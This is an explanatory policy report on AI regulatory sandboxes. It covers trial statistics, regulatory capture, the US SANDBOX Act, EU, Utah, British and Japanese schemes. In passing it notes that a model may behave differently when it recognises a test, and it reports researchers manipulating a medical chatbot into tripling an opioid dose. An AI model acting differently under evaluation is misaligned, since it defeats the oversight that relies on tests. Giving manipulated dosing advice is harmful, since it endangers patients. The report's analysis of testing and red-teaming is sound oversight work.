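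Suppose a product fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials would be less than 5%.

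Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover roughly 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, though with many versions of its software.

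Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe once in every 10,000 deployments, where a deployment means one organisation using the system. A trial with 100 deployments has a 99% chance of ending without a catastrophe. If the system were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be 90%, so the trial would probably look equally reassuring in either case. The regulator would need 30,000 deployments without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the rate down to one in 10,000. If that were the true rate, it should expect about three catastrophes in that many deployments.

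Real AI deployments are also not independent, because thousands of companies may use copies of one model, and a flaw in the model is present in every copy. Attackers search for such flaws, so the failure rate can jump once somebody publishes a working attack. A clean record from 30,000 copies may therefore be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Near misses, stress tests and safety margins

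Regulators can't wait for enough rare disasters to measure how often they happen, so they need evidence from smaller events, such as near misses. The catastrophe in the last example might take two steps. The system gets past its main safeguard once in 100 deployments, and the backup then fails in one of every 100 such cases. A trial of 1,000 deployments would produce about ten near misses, enough to show that the main safeguard can fail. But ten successes are far too few to show that the backup works 99% of the time. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300 near misses without a catastrophe. At one near miss per 100 deployments, the regulator would need the same 30,000 deployments as before.

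In a stress test, engineers could switch off the main safeguard in a closed environment and attack the backup 300 times. This can replace years of waiting for the main safeguard to fail, as long as the test resembles real use and the two safeguards don't share a weakness. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, and an attacker skilled enough to beat the main safeguard may be unusually good at beating the backup.

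Safety margins help when estimates are imprecise. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge can carry sets the limit well below the best estimate. A regulator could likewise halt an AI trial well before the system reaches a worrying level of ability, or give it access to far fewer computers than seems safe. But somebody still has to know which ability is dangerous and how to measure it.

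Near misses, stress tests and safety margins can support a good argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, but they don't measure how often one would happen. A near miss sometimes reveals a danger nobody had thought of, whereas people design stress tests and margins around dangers they already know about. Regulators therefore need companies to report near misses, including embarrassing ones.

### Five doublings in 18 months

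AI also changes while regulators are learning about it. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and the government outlined a revision 18 months later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled five times in that period, AI that could complete a one-hour task when parliament voted would be able to complete 32-hour tasks by the time of the outline. METR's measurements roughly match this rate, at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, although the later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

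The mismatch of speeds in this calculation means that evidence from a trial goes out of date quickly, especially evidence that a model can't do something. But the calculation does not measure risk. A model that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous, and one that is much better at software may be only slightly better at something else.

Supporters of agile governance can reply that ordinary legislation is often slower. Japan took nine years to move cryptocurrency into its securities law, and US officials took as long to propose general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. But Japan's e-scooter law took under four years, and 18 months is quick for a government to decide that its own law needs penalties. This is a good reason to prefer agile methods, but it doesn't show that they are fast enough for AI, because developers don't wait for even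 the fastest government. Japan's 18 months also produced only the outline of a bill, which parliament still has to pass.

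## Do sandboxes let companies shape the rules in their own favour?

A regulator learns from a sandbox by working closely with the companies in it, which also gives those companies chances to influence the regulator. Researchers have described many ways that industry influences AI policy, but there is little evidence on whether sandboxes lead to worse rules. The risk is easier to see in a bill before the US Senate, which would favour companies at almost every stage of an AI sandbox.

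### How capture could happen

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. In a sandbox, lobbying for such help would matter most when officials draft the permanent rule, because a company that has finished its trial has good reason to suggest a standard its own product already meets for everyone else. Lobbying could also get a well-connected company into the sandbox while its rival is left out.

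Officials also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of advanced AI. When a regulator sets the conditions of a trial, a company can use its knowledge to propose a measure of success that it expects to meet. For example, the developer of an AI loan adviser might suggest counting satisfied customers instead of customers who later fall behind on repayments. A company can also influence how officials judge the results by choosing which data to emphasise.

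Regulators can come to favour companies in a sandbox without any corruption. A case officer who has helped a start-up for six months may want it to succeed, and may hope to work in the industry one day. That could make the officer judge the trial generously, and could make the regulator slow to punish the company years later, especially if the regulator has been presenting the company as a success.

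Governments also compete to attract companies, which can weaken selection and trial conditions. Arizona welcomed Uber's self-driving cars without a special permit just after California cancelled their registrations. Hilary Allen, an American law professor who studies financial sandboxes, has warned that such competition can lead regulators to trade away consumer protection and financial stability.

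Groups outside a sandbox also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, media companies and health-care providers, among others. These groups could press a regulator to block a useful product, so a strict decision may also be the result of regulatory capture.

### What would count as evidence

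Researchers could look for capture by making the comparisons below, but each sign also has a more innocent explanation.

| Possible sign of capture | Useful comparison | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured entrants | Acceptance rates for similar applicants with and without political connections | Connected companies may be better prepared |
| Rules that match participants' proposals | The final rule against proposals from participants and from outsiders | Participants may have had the best evidence |
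| Weak action against former participants | Penalties for similar misconduct by companies that never entered | Former participants may report problems sooner |
| Unpublished results | The number of trials against the number of public reports | Reports may contain trade secrets |

The sandboxes in Britain, Japan and South Korea show some of these signs, such as Japan's missing figures on how many tests changed the law, but nobody has made the comparisons needed to tell whether companies are shaping the rules in their own favour. In South Korea, financial technology companies are getting a smaller share of approvals. This may mean that established institutions have learned to use a scheme intended for newcomers, or just that more of these institutions applied.

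### What researchers have found

Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, who study the politics of finance, describe sandboxes as "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator's involvement makes a financial product look safer than it is, even if the trial did little to reduce the danger. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes a similar criticism, that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without dealing with risks to the whole financial system. The early rise in investment in British sandbox companies fits this account, but could also mean that the FCA was good at choosing companies. The riskwashing argument explains how a sandbox could mislead people, but not how often this has happened.

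Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked at AI policy more broadly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewing 17 experts on American policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Interviews are a good way to find out how influence works, but 17 experts' opinions aren't enough to determine how much it has changed the rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go further, treating industry influence as a threat to the rule of law and accusing governments of complicity. Agenda-setting is particularly relevant to sandboxes, because the applicant usually chooses which rule to challenge in the trial.

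One theory of capture predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, also cited far more legal and government sources than businesses did, so companies may be leaving the detailed argument to them.

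This is evidence against one form of capture, but it is only mildly reassuring about sandboxes. Citation counts don't measure influence. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and other studies that found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what agencies did. Comments are also public, so a university can answer a company's claims, whereas the most persuasive evidence in a sandbox is usually test data that outsiders can't see.

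### How a sandbox can weaken incumbents

Companies lobby regulators with or without a sandbox. A well-run trial can reduce their advantage, because officials see the product in use and can demand data that a lobbyist would leave out. It can also expose conduct that established companies have little reason to disclose, such as British banks refusing accounts to sandbox start-ups.

Sandboxes may help small companies most. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret an unclear rule or lobby to change it, while a start-up may have to give up. In the British funding study by Cornelli and colleagues, younger companies gained more from entry. But applying takes time and legal skill, and The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether small companies can manage the process even when entry is free. Whether a sandbox helps newcomers depends a lot on who gets in and whether competitors can later use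 what the regulator learned.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in the U.S. Senate on 10 September 2025. The bill would create a federal AI sandbox run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies could seek exemptions from almost any federal regulation, including those Congress had ordered an agency to write. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that companies would still have to obey statutes and state laws, and that consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

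Any company under US jurisdiction could apply if it had a business in the country or planned to set one up soon. The bill sets no size limit, so the largest frontier developers would qualify. It also covers any business model or production method that uses AI "in whole or in part", so a factory that uses AI to schedule shifts could at least try to apply.

OSTP would send each application to the agencies responsible for the relevant rules. An agency would have 90 days to decide, which could be extended once by 30 days, and if it missed the deadline, OSTP could presume that it had no objection. An agency that refused would have to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely the harm was, and why it couldn't approve part of the request. The company could appeal to OSTP, which could overrule the agency. OSTP could also propose waivers of its own for companies to use, and if an agency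 refused one, OSTP would decide its own appeal.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and not fixed the breach. By comparison, tests in the FCA's sandbox last about six months.

Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours, but if a company broke its agreement, OSTP would have to give it at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver. The bill contains no faster procedure for a dangerous product. By comparison, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways within six days of the first incident in November 2026. The bill also defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which might not include savings lost through an AI system's bad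 advice.

Every year OSTP would send Congress a list of regulations it thought should be amended or repealed because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could act on the list by simple majority, without the usual opportunities to delay a vote. Read literally, the bill also requires OSTP to explain why every rule that companies had asked to have waived should be amended or repealed, even if an agency had refused the waiver as too dangerous. That may be poor drafting, but it gives a trial little chance to show that a rule works.

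Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *SANDBOX Act* listed it as still with the committee that Cruz chairs. Another bill, the CLARITY Act, includes a similar idea called "AI Innovation Labs". In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* announced opposition to these labs.

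### The dispute over the bill

Cruz presents the bill as a way to help American companies compete with China without abandoning safeguards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he argued that developers need room to test products without interference from outdated federal rules. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, so it could see which rules caused the most trouble. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, support the bill.

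Some rules do need changing. Transport regulations often assume a human driver, and Kraus argues that self-driving vehicles need new standards rather than none. The bill would let Congress write such standards but does not encourage it to amend rules rather than repeal them. Other rules on industry's list protect people directly. The Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, because some AI models' decisions are hard to explain. But without an explanation, a borrower may have no way to spot a mistake.

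Cruz told a Senate hearing that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" and that people who create or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That is true of statutes, but a company with a waiver would be exempt from a regulation that still bound its competitors. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that exemptions for individual businesses are a way to hand out political favours. An exemption can be worth more to a company than repeal of the regulation, because its rivals keep paying to comply.

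In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026), Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress call the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's text supports "broad", since it covers nearly every federal regulation and any business that uses some AI. "Unprecedented" also seems fair, because Congress already has a fast procedure for overturning recent rules, but Cruz's bill would extend one to old rules too. It is harder to judge whether innovation is only a pretext, because an honest supporter of AI who thought most regulation was useless might write the same bill. The bill's practical effect might be smaller than either side expects, since the Trump administration is already repealing rules by other means.

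The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) supports AI sandboxes but argues that the United States needs better-designed ones. The bill's stated purposes are to encourage AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, and do not include finding out whether a rule protects people.

### Safeguards against capture

Little direct evidence shows which safeguards work in sandboxes, so the case for each depends on the kind of regulatory capture it would make harder.

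Publishing results makes it harder for a company or regulator to report only successes. To be useful, the published results have to include refused applications, failed trials and the measures of success agreed at the start. The SANDBOX Act does fairly well on this, because it would require OSTP to give Congress an annual account of the waivers, the harms and the number of consumers affected. But companies would not have to publicly disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and some might claim that their failure rates qualify. Published reports are also unreliable if companies leave out important facts, as Cruise did when its crash report omitted that a pedestrian had been dragged. Regulators therefore need to inspect the original records. The bill gives that right to OSTP but not to the agencies whose rules OSTP would waive.

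Outside reviewers can challenge a regulator that has grown too close to a company, provided they are independent and can recommend stopping a trial as well as approving one. Independent reviewers are hard to find in AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. A regulator could pay reviewers from public funds and require them to declare their interests, but excluding everybody with industry experience would leave few people able to understand the tests.

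Public-interest representatives could speak for people who bear the risks of a trial without receiving any of the profits. According to a letter opposing the SANDBOX Act, published by the WGA, an American screenwriters' union, agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but not the communities at risk. A general sandbox bill from Sen. Mike Lee's office reserves advisory board seats for small businesses. That may help newcomers against large companies, but small businesses also want waivers and can't represent the public. Civil-society groups seem able to contribute more than objections, since their comments in the study by Tran and colleagues cited 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. They would need access to the test data, and money to pay staff to study it.

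Cooling-off periods stop officials from taking jobs with companies they have recently supervised. This weakens the incentive to please a future employer, but a long ban may also deter the specialists regulators most need, and it doesn't prevent officials from coming to share a company's outlook. Giving the final decision to somebody who did not help run the trial would address both problems with less risk of deterring specialists. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, the same office, OSTP, could propose a waiver, overrule the agency that refused it, renew it for up to ten years and then recommend that Congress repeal the rule.

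## What do existing AI sandboxes cover?

Many governments run AI sandboxes, though the US Congress hasn't created a federal one. These sandboxes mostly test applications, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot that renews prescriptions, rather than the frontier models those applications may be built on. There is no public record of a frontier developer testing an unreleased model in any of them.

### Ninety sandboxes, loosely defined

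The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including 17 in the United States and 11 in Britain. Its broad definition includes schemes that test AI alongside other technologies, such as Japan's national sandbox, and some projects that don't call themselves sandboxes. The oldest entry, from 2015, is a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration uses to study data and new tools.

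Of the 90, 49 are regulatory sandboxes, 23 are operational ones that provide technical test facilities, and 18 are hybrids.

The Datasphere Initiative's previous count, published in February 2025, was 31. Most of the increase to 90 comes from researchers finding older schemes or counting more generously, since the launch dates in the new report show that 69 were already open by the end of 2024. Seventeen opened in 2024, 13 in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026.

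Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is a hybrid. It pairs organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing companies, which look for false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious instructions. By May 2026 it had tested 30 applications from 14 industries. One of them, FinMate, drafts case reports for people investigating money laundering. The main lesson from the pilot was that a single test isn't enough, because an application's risks change as its developers update it. Many participants moved to continuous testing.

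### What the EU's AI Act offers

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and many governments were going to miss it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, gave final approval to an amendment simplifying the Act. The amendment moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027.

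A company enters with a plan agreed with the national authority. Officials then help it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explain what the Act requires. At the end, the company can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the results. The company can use these documents to show that a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. Inspectors must take them into account favourably, which should speed up approval. The public may never see the exit report, because the company and the authority must both agree to publish it.

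The most valuable benefit is probably protection from fines. Breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A participant that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, even if the guidance turns out to be wrong. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law also helped supervise the trial and gave guidance.

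Participants remain liable for any damage they do to third parties. If a hiring tool on trial wrongly rejected hundreds of applicants, the authority might be unable to fine the company, but the applicants could still seek compensation under ordinary law. This division is sensible because the applicants did not receive the official guidance and should not bear the losses if it was wrong. Officials can also suspend or end a trial if they find a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

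A sandbox may include tests in real-world conditions, with safeguards that the company and the authority agree on beforehand. The Act also allows such tests of many high-risk systems outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. The company needs approval for its test plan and normally the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. A hiring tool can meet this requirement if a recruiter can reopen a rejected application, but some harms are hard to undo.

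The Commission has been drafting more detailed rules for the sandboxes. A draft described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* would let small companies take part for free and allow authorities to recover their costs from larger ones.

The Datasphere Initiative's map shows 19 AI sandboxes in 14 EU countries, including some that governments set up for purposes other than the AI Act. The map suggests that the other 13 member states had no national AI sandbox of any kind in mid-2026, unless the researchers missed some.

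Spain started early and has the clearest results. It selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025 and used the experience to publish 16 guides to complying with the Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight. This regulatory learning also helps companies outside the sandbox, but it doesn't show whether the 12 systems became safer or whether companies that follow the guides will cause less harm.

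### The Council's common principles

On 4 December 2026 the Council agreed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, less than three months after the Commission proposed it. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, describes the proposal as aimed at areas where EU law doesn't already provide for sandboxes. The recommendation therefore adds to the AI Act's sandboxes rather than replacing them.

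According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the text recommends that governments set clear entry conditions, which could cover liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a product will reach the market after the trial. It encourages cross-border trials, with an agreement on which authority is responsible for what. Governments should also have a way to halt a trial that is going badly or might hurt somebody, a step missing from the World Economic Forum's six-stage model.

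Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the proposal is more ambitious than it looks, calling it a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". National trials could show which rules are obstacles, and the EU could then simplify them. The recommendation also asks governments to collect and analyse the results of experiments and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. If governments do this, researchers might finally be able to compare sandboxes across countries, but the recommendation isn't binding, so a government could choose not to publish embarrassing results.

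### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah has one of the most active AI sandboxes in the United States. Under a 2024 law, its Office of AI Policy can sign an agreement with a company that relaxes a state rule or reduces the penalty for breaking it during a trial. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reports that the office is also using the trials to study where the state might need more regulation, whereas the SANDBOX Act would have officials look mainly for rules to repeal.

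The office's first agreement gave ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers, time to correct certain breaches before the state would punish it. In 2025 Utah passed a law requiring mental-health chatbots to tell users that they are not human and banning the sale of users' health information. The law came too soon to be based much on data from the ElizaChat trial, but the office had also studied the subject and consulted experts.

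A trial with the start-up Doctronic, announced in January 2026, goes much further by letting the company's AI renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. After the patient confirms that they are in Utah, the system checks their existing prescriptions and asks about symptoms and side effects. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common medicines but excludes opioid painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

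Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can handle that class alone. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the AI. Before the trial, the company gave the state evidence that the AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether to renew a prescription.

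The 250 reviews are a much better safeguard than a general promise of human oversight because they happen before patients depend on the AI. But they can't rule out uncommon errors. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without a serious mistake would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 12 in 1,000. Doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals in a class without finding a serious mistake to lower that bound to one in 1,000.

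Use by ordinary patients is also unlikely to show what happens when someone tries to trick the system. In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that its researchers had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a recommended dose of the opioid OxyContin. The Utah trial excludes opioids and has protections that the public chatbot lacks, so this was not a failure of the trial. But it shows why a regulator should hire both people to attack a system and doctors to check its routine work.

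Utah was still studying its trials in September 2026. For Doctronic, it would be most useful to know how often doctors overruled the AI in each class of medicine and how serious those disagreements were, which would be much more informative than a count of satisfied patients.

### Britain's regulators and the AI Growth Lab

In Britain, individual regulators run most AI sandboxes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started AI Live Testing in late 2025 for financial companies that are ready to use an AI system with British customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The FCA and a technical partner help each company decide how to measure the system's performance and risks. A separate FCA scheme gives companies at an earlier stage access to computing tools from the chipmaker Nvidia, but the FCA isn't examining Nvidia's products there.

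The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tests medical AI in a sandbox called the AI Airlock. In November 2026 it announced another sandbox for digital mental-health technologies (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). The new sandbox will examine how regulators can evaluate the safety measures in these products.

The government also wants a sandbox for the whole economy, and in October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence on the idea. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products and services that current rules hold back, with safeguards and close monitoring.

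The version that opened in 2026 is much weaker. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* announced in June that law firms, conveyancers and legal technology companies would be the first participants. Three legal regulators and the data protection regulator advise them together, so a company should not get four different answers. But all legal requirements stay the same, and taking part doesn't count as approval. Applications opened on 3 August, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). In November the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, citing Britain's Ministry of Justice, reported that the first results were due within weeks.

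The UK government needs new powers to waive rules, and it plans to seek them in a Regulating for Growth Bill. The government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains that ministers could temporarily change or switch off legislation for approved companies testing in the live market. They could make the change permanent if a test showed that the new approach was safe and effective. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still described such powers as a plan in September.

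Britain's Regulating for Growth Bill could avoid the main problem with South Korea's sandboxes, where companies' exemptions run out before anyone changes the law. It would also let ministers alter laws passed by Parliament, possibly on the evidence of a few well-supervised volunteers. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, thinks the bill has a reasonable chance of helping regulators adapt faster, but doubts it can make sandbox changes permanent quickly. He also expects it to make British regulation more complicated.

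### Staff, borders and reluctant companies

AI sandboxes need officials who understand both the law and the technology, and few do. The Datasphere Initiative concludes that public authorities need more knowledge and capacity to work with companies properly. Authorities can bring in outside experts to run the tests, as Singapore does with its testing companies, but officials still have to judge whether the tests were the right ones. If the experts also sell their services to the companies in the sandbox, they have a reason not to be too critical.

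Coordination is a problem because a sandbox result usually counts in only one country. A company that tests a medical tool in Spain may have to repeat much of the work elsewhere, and even within one country it may need to satisfy several regulators. Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, argues for a common European system of sandboxes that would help public institutions retain what they learn from supervision. Hidalgo is the AI director of Adigital, a Spanish industry association, but insists that the aim is to support companies better, not to loosen the rules. The Council's recommendation is a small step in this direction. Britain's FCA and Singapore's financial regulator have also agreed to work together on AI testing.

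Common standards would save companies money, but they could also spread a mistake. If one authority overlooks a danger and 26 others accept its conclusions, the product reaches the whole EU without a proper check. Sharing test methods and data is therefore safer than automatically accepting another country's conclusions.

Companies also have reasons to avoid sandboxes. The companies that the Datasphere Initiative consulted worried about trade secrets, liability, slow reviews and what would happen after the trial. One participant warned that a sandbox can't be a "side hustle" and needs a dedicated team, which a company with ten employees may not have. Sandboxes that don't relax any rules can look especially unattractive, because a company has to show the regulator its problems without getting an exemption in return.

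Good advice can be more useful than an exemption from the law. Two companies in the Norwegian data protection authority's sandbox improved their designs without asking for an exemption. Finterai, a start-up, wanted to help banks detect money laundering together, but privacy rules stop banks from pooling their customers' transactions. It explored federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. Secure Practice wanted to profile employees' cybersecurity habits so that it could offer them suitable training. It worked with the authority on ways to stop employers from identifying individuals in the risk data.

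A sandbox can also attract companies that want to shape emerging standards. The Datasphere Initiative encourages businesses to see this as one reason to participate, but such influence is what worries people about regulatory capture.

### Applications and frontier models

An application and the model underneath it need different tests. A bank's chatbot might run on a frontier model that thousands of other companies use. The bank can test whether the chatbot gives customers correct information, but that test shows very little about whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

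| Scheme | What it examines |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | AI systems, such as the 12 high-risk ones in Spain's pilot |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Applications that organisations have built with generative AI |
| Utah's agreements | Particular uses, such as prescription renewals |
| FCA's AI Live Testing | Systems that financial companies are about to use |
| MHRA's AI Airlock | Medical products |
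| Britain's advisory AI Growth Lab | Products and services, so far only in the legal sector |

All six sandboxes examine applications. Some find faults that come from the underlying model, such as false statements or vulnerability to malicious instructions, but only as those faults appear in one product. None has publicly reported a trial in which a frontier developer submitted an unreleased model. A confidential trial is possible, though a government would probably publicize such a success.

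This isn't surprising, because the EU's sandboxes are for "AI systems", which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. The Commission supervises the models, while national authorities run most sandboxes. A frontier developer also has little use for a waiver if no rule prevents it from releasing its model. By contrast, the start-up Doctronic needed Utah's permission because the law reserved prescribing for licensed professionals.

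The closest to an exception is an EU-level sandbox that the Commission proposed in November 2025, to start in 2028. The Commission's AI Office would run it for applications whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Companies such as OpenAI and Google could take part, but only with their applications.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. These arrangements are not regulatory sandboxes, because the institute isn't a regulator and can't block a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified gaps in British oversight, including the lack of legal powers to gain access to models and to stop dangerous ones. So four British regulators can help a law firm test a tool for drafting contracts, but the government can't require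 the developer of the underlying model to provide that model for testing.

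## Why is Japan adding penalties to its AI law?

Japan's government, like Britain's, has depended on AI developers choosing to co-operate. Under Japan's AI law of May 2025, officials can investigate and advise companies, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty, and some companies have declined to help with an investigation. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and would penalise them for defying the government but not for running an unsafe system.

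### A law to promote AI

Parliament passed the law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a law to "promote, and lightly regulate" AI. The Cabinet Office's 2025 slides on AI policy, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*, call not using AI the greatest risk. In 2024 about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

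The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every minister. Article 7 obliges businesses that use AI to co-operate with the government's AI policies. Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI and to analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Neither article carries a penalty, so the duty to co-operate works much like soft law despite being in a statute.

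The Act requires the government to examine how the law is working as circumstances change and to take any measures it finds necessary. The government also planned to revise its basic plan for AI every year for the time being, and so far it has moved faster. Ministers adopted the first plan in December 2025. About six months later, the government published a draft revision prompted by advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The second plan followed in July 2026. But a plan can only redirect money and officials' attention, so the government has to amend the law to make a company hand over information.

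### Why official advice often works in Japan

*中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group under it, gives the reasons for leaving out penalties. The council and study group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought that binding rules take a long time to define and can hold a new field back. They also worried that a new regulation might make Japanese companies, which generally take compliance seriously, more hesitant about research and new products than the rule required. The report therefore recommended legal restrictions only where the government could not expect companies to deal with a problem voluntarily.

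Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, official recommendations that are not legally binding, to steer companies. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a 2026 review of Japan's AI policy in which Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo examined the role of this practice. They argue that voluntary guidelines can constrain Japanese companies because managers care about compliance and reputation, and because ministries work closely with organised business.

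Companies are also more likely to follow non-binding advice when they expect to need the government's cooperation later. A bank that ignores a ministry's request this year may need the same ministry's approval next year. The e-scooter companies had a similar reason to listen when the police asked for stronger measures against drunk riding, because they hoped to keep the rules that had made their business possible.

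A foreign frontier developer may have less to lose. It can sell a chatbot over the internet without a Japanese licence, and most of its staff and customers may be elsewhere. The interim report noted that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, and said distance could make it harder to get their co-operation. It said any rules should explicitly cover them, and suggested that officials could work through their Japanese offices. Those offices give the government some influence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all want Japanese customers, and a public dispute could put some of them off.

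### What happened when the government asked

The Cabinet Office slides described surveys under Article 16 as the core of the government's effort to track changing risks. A year later, the working group reviewing the Act reported in an outline that some companies had not co-operated with a government investigation under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026).

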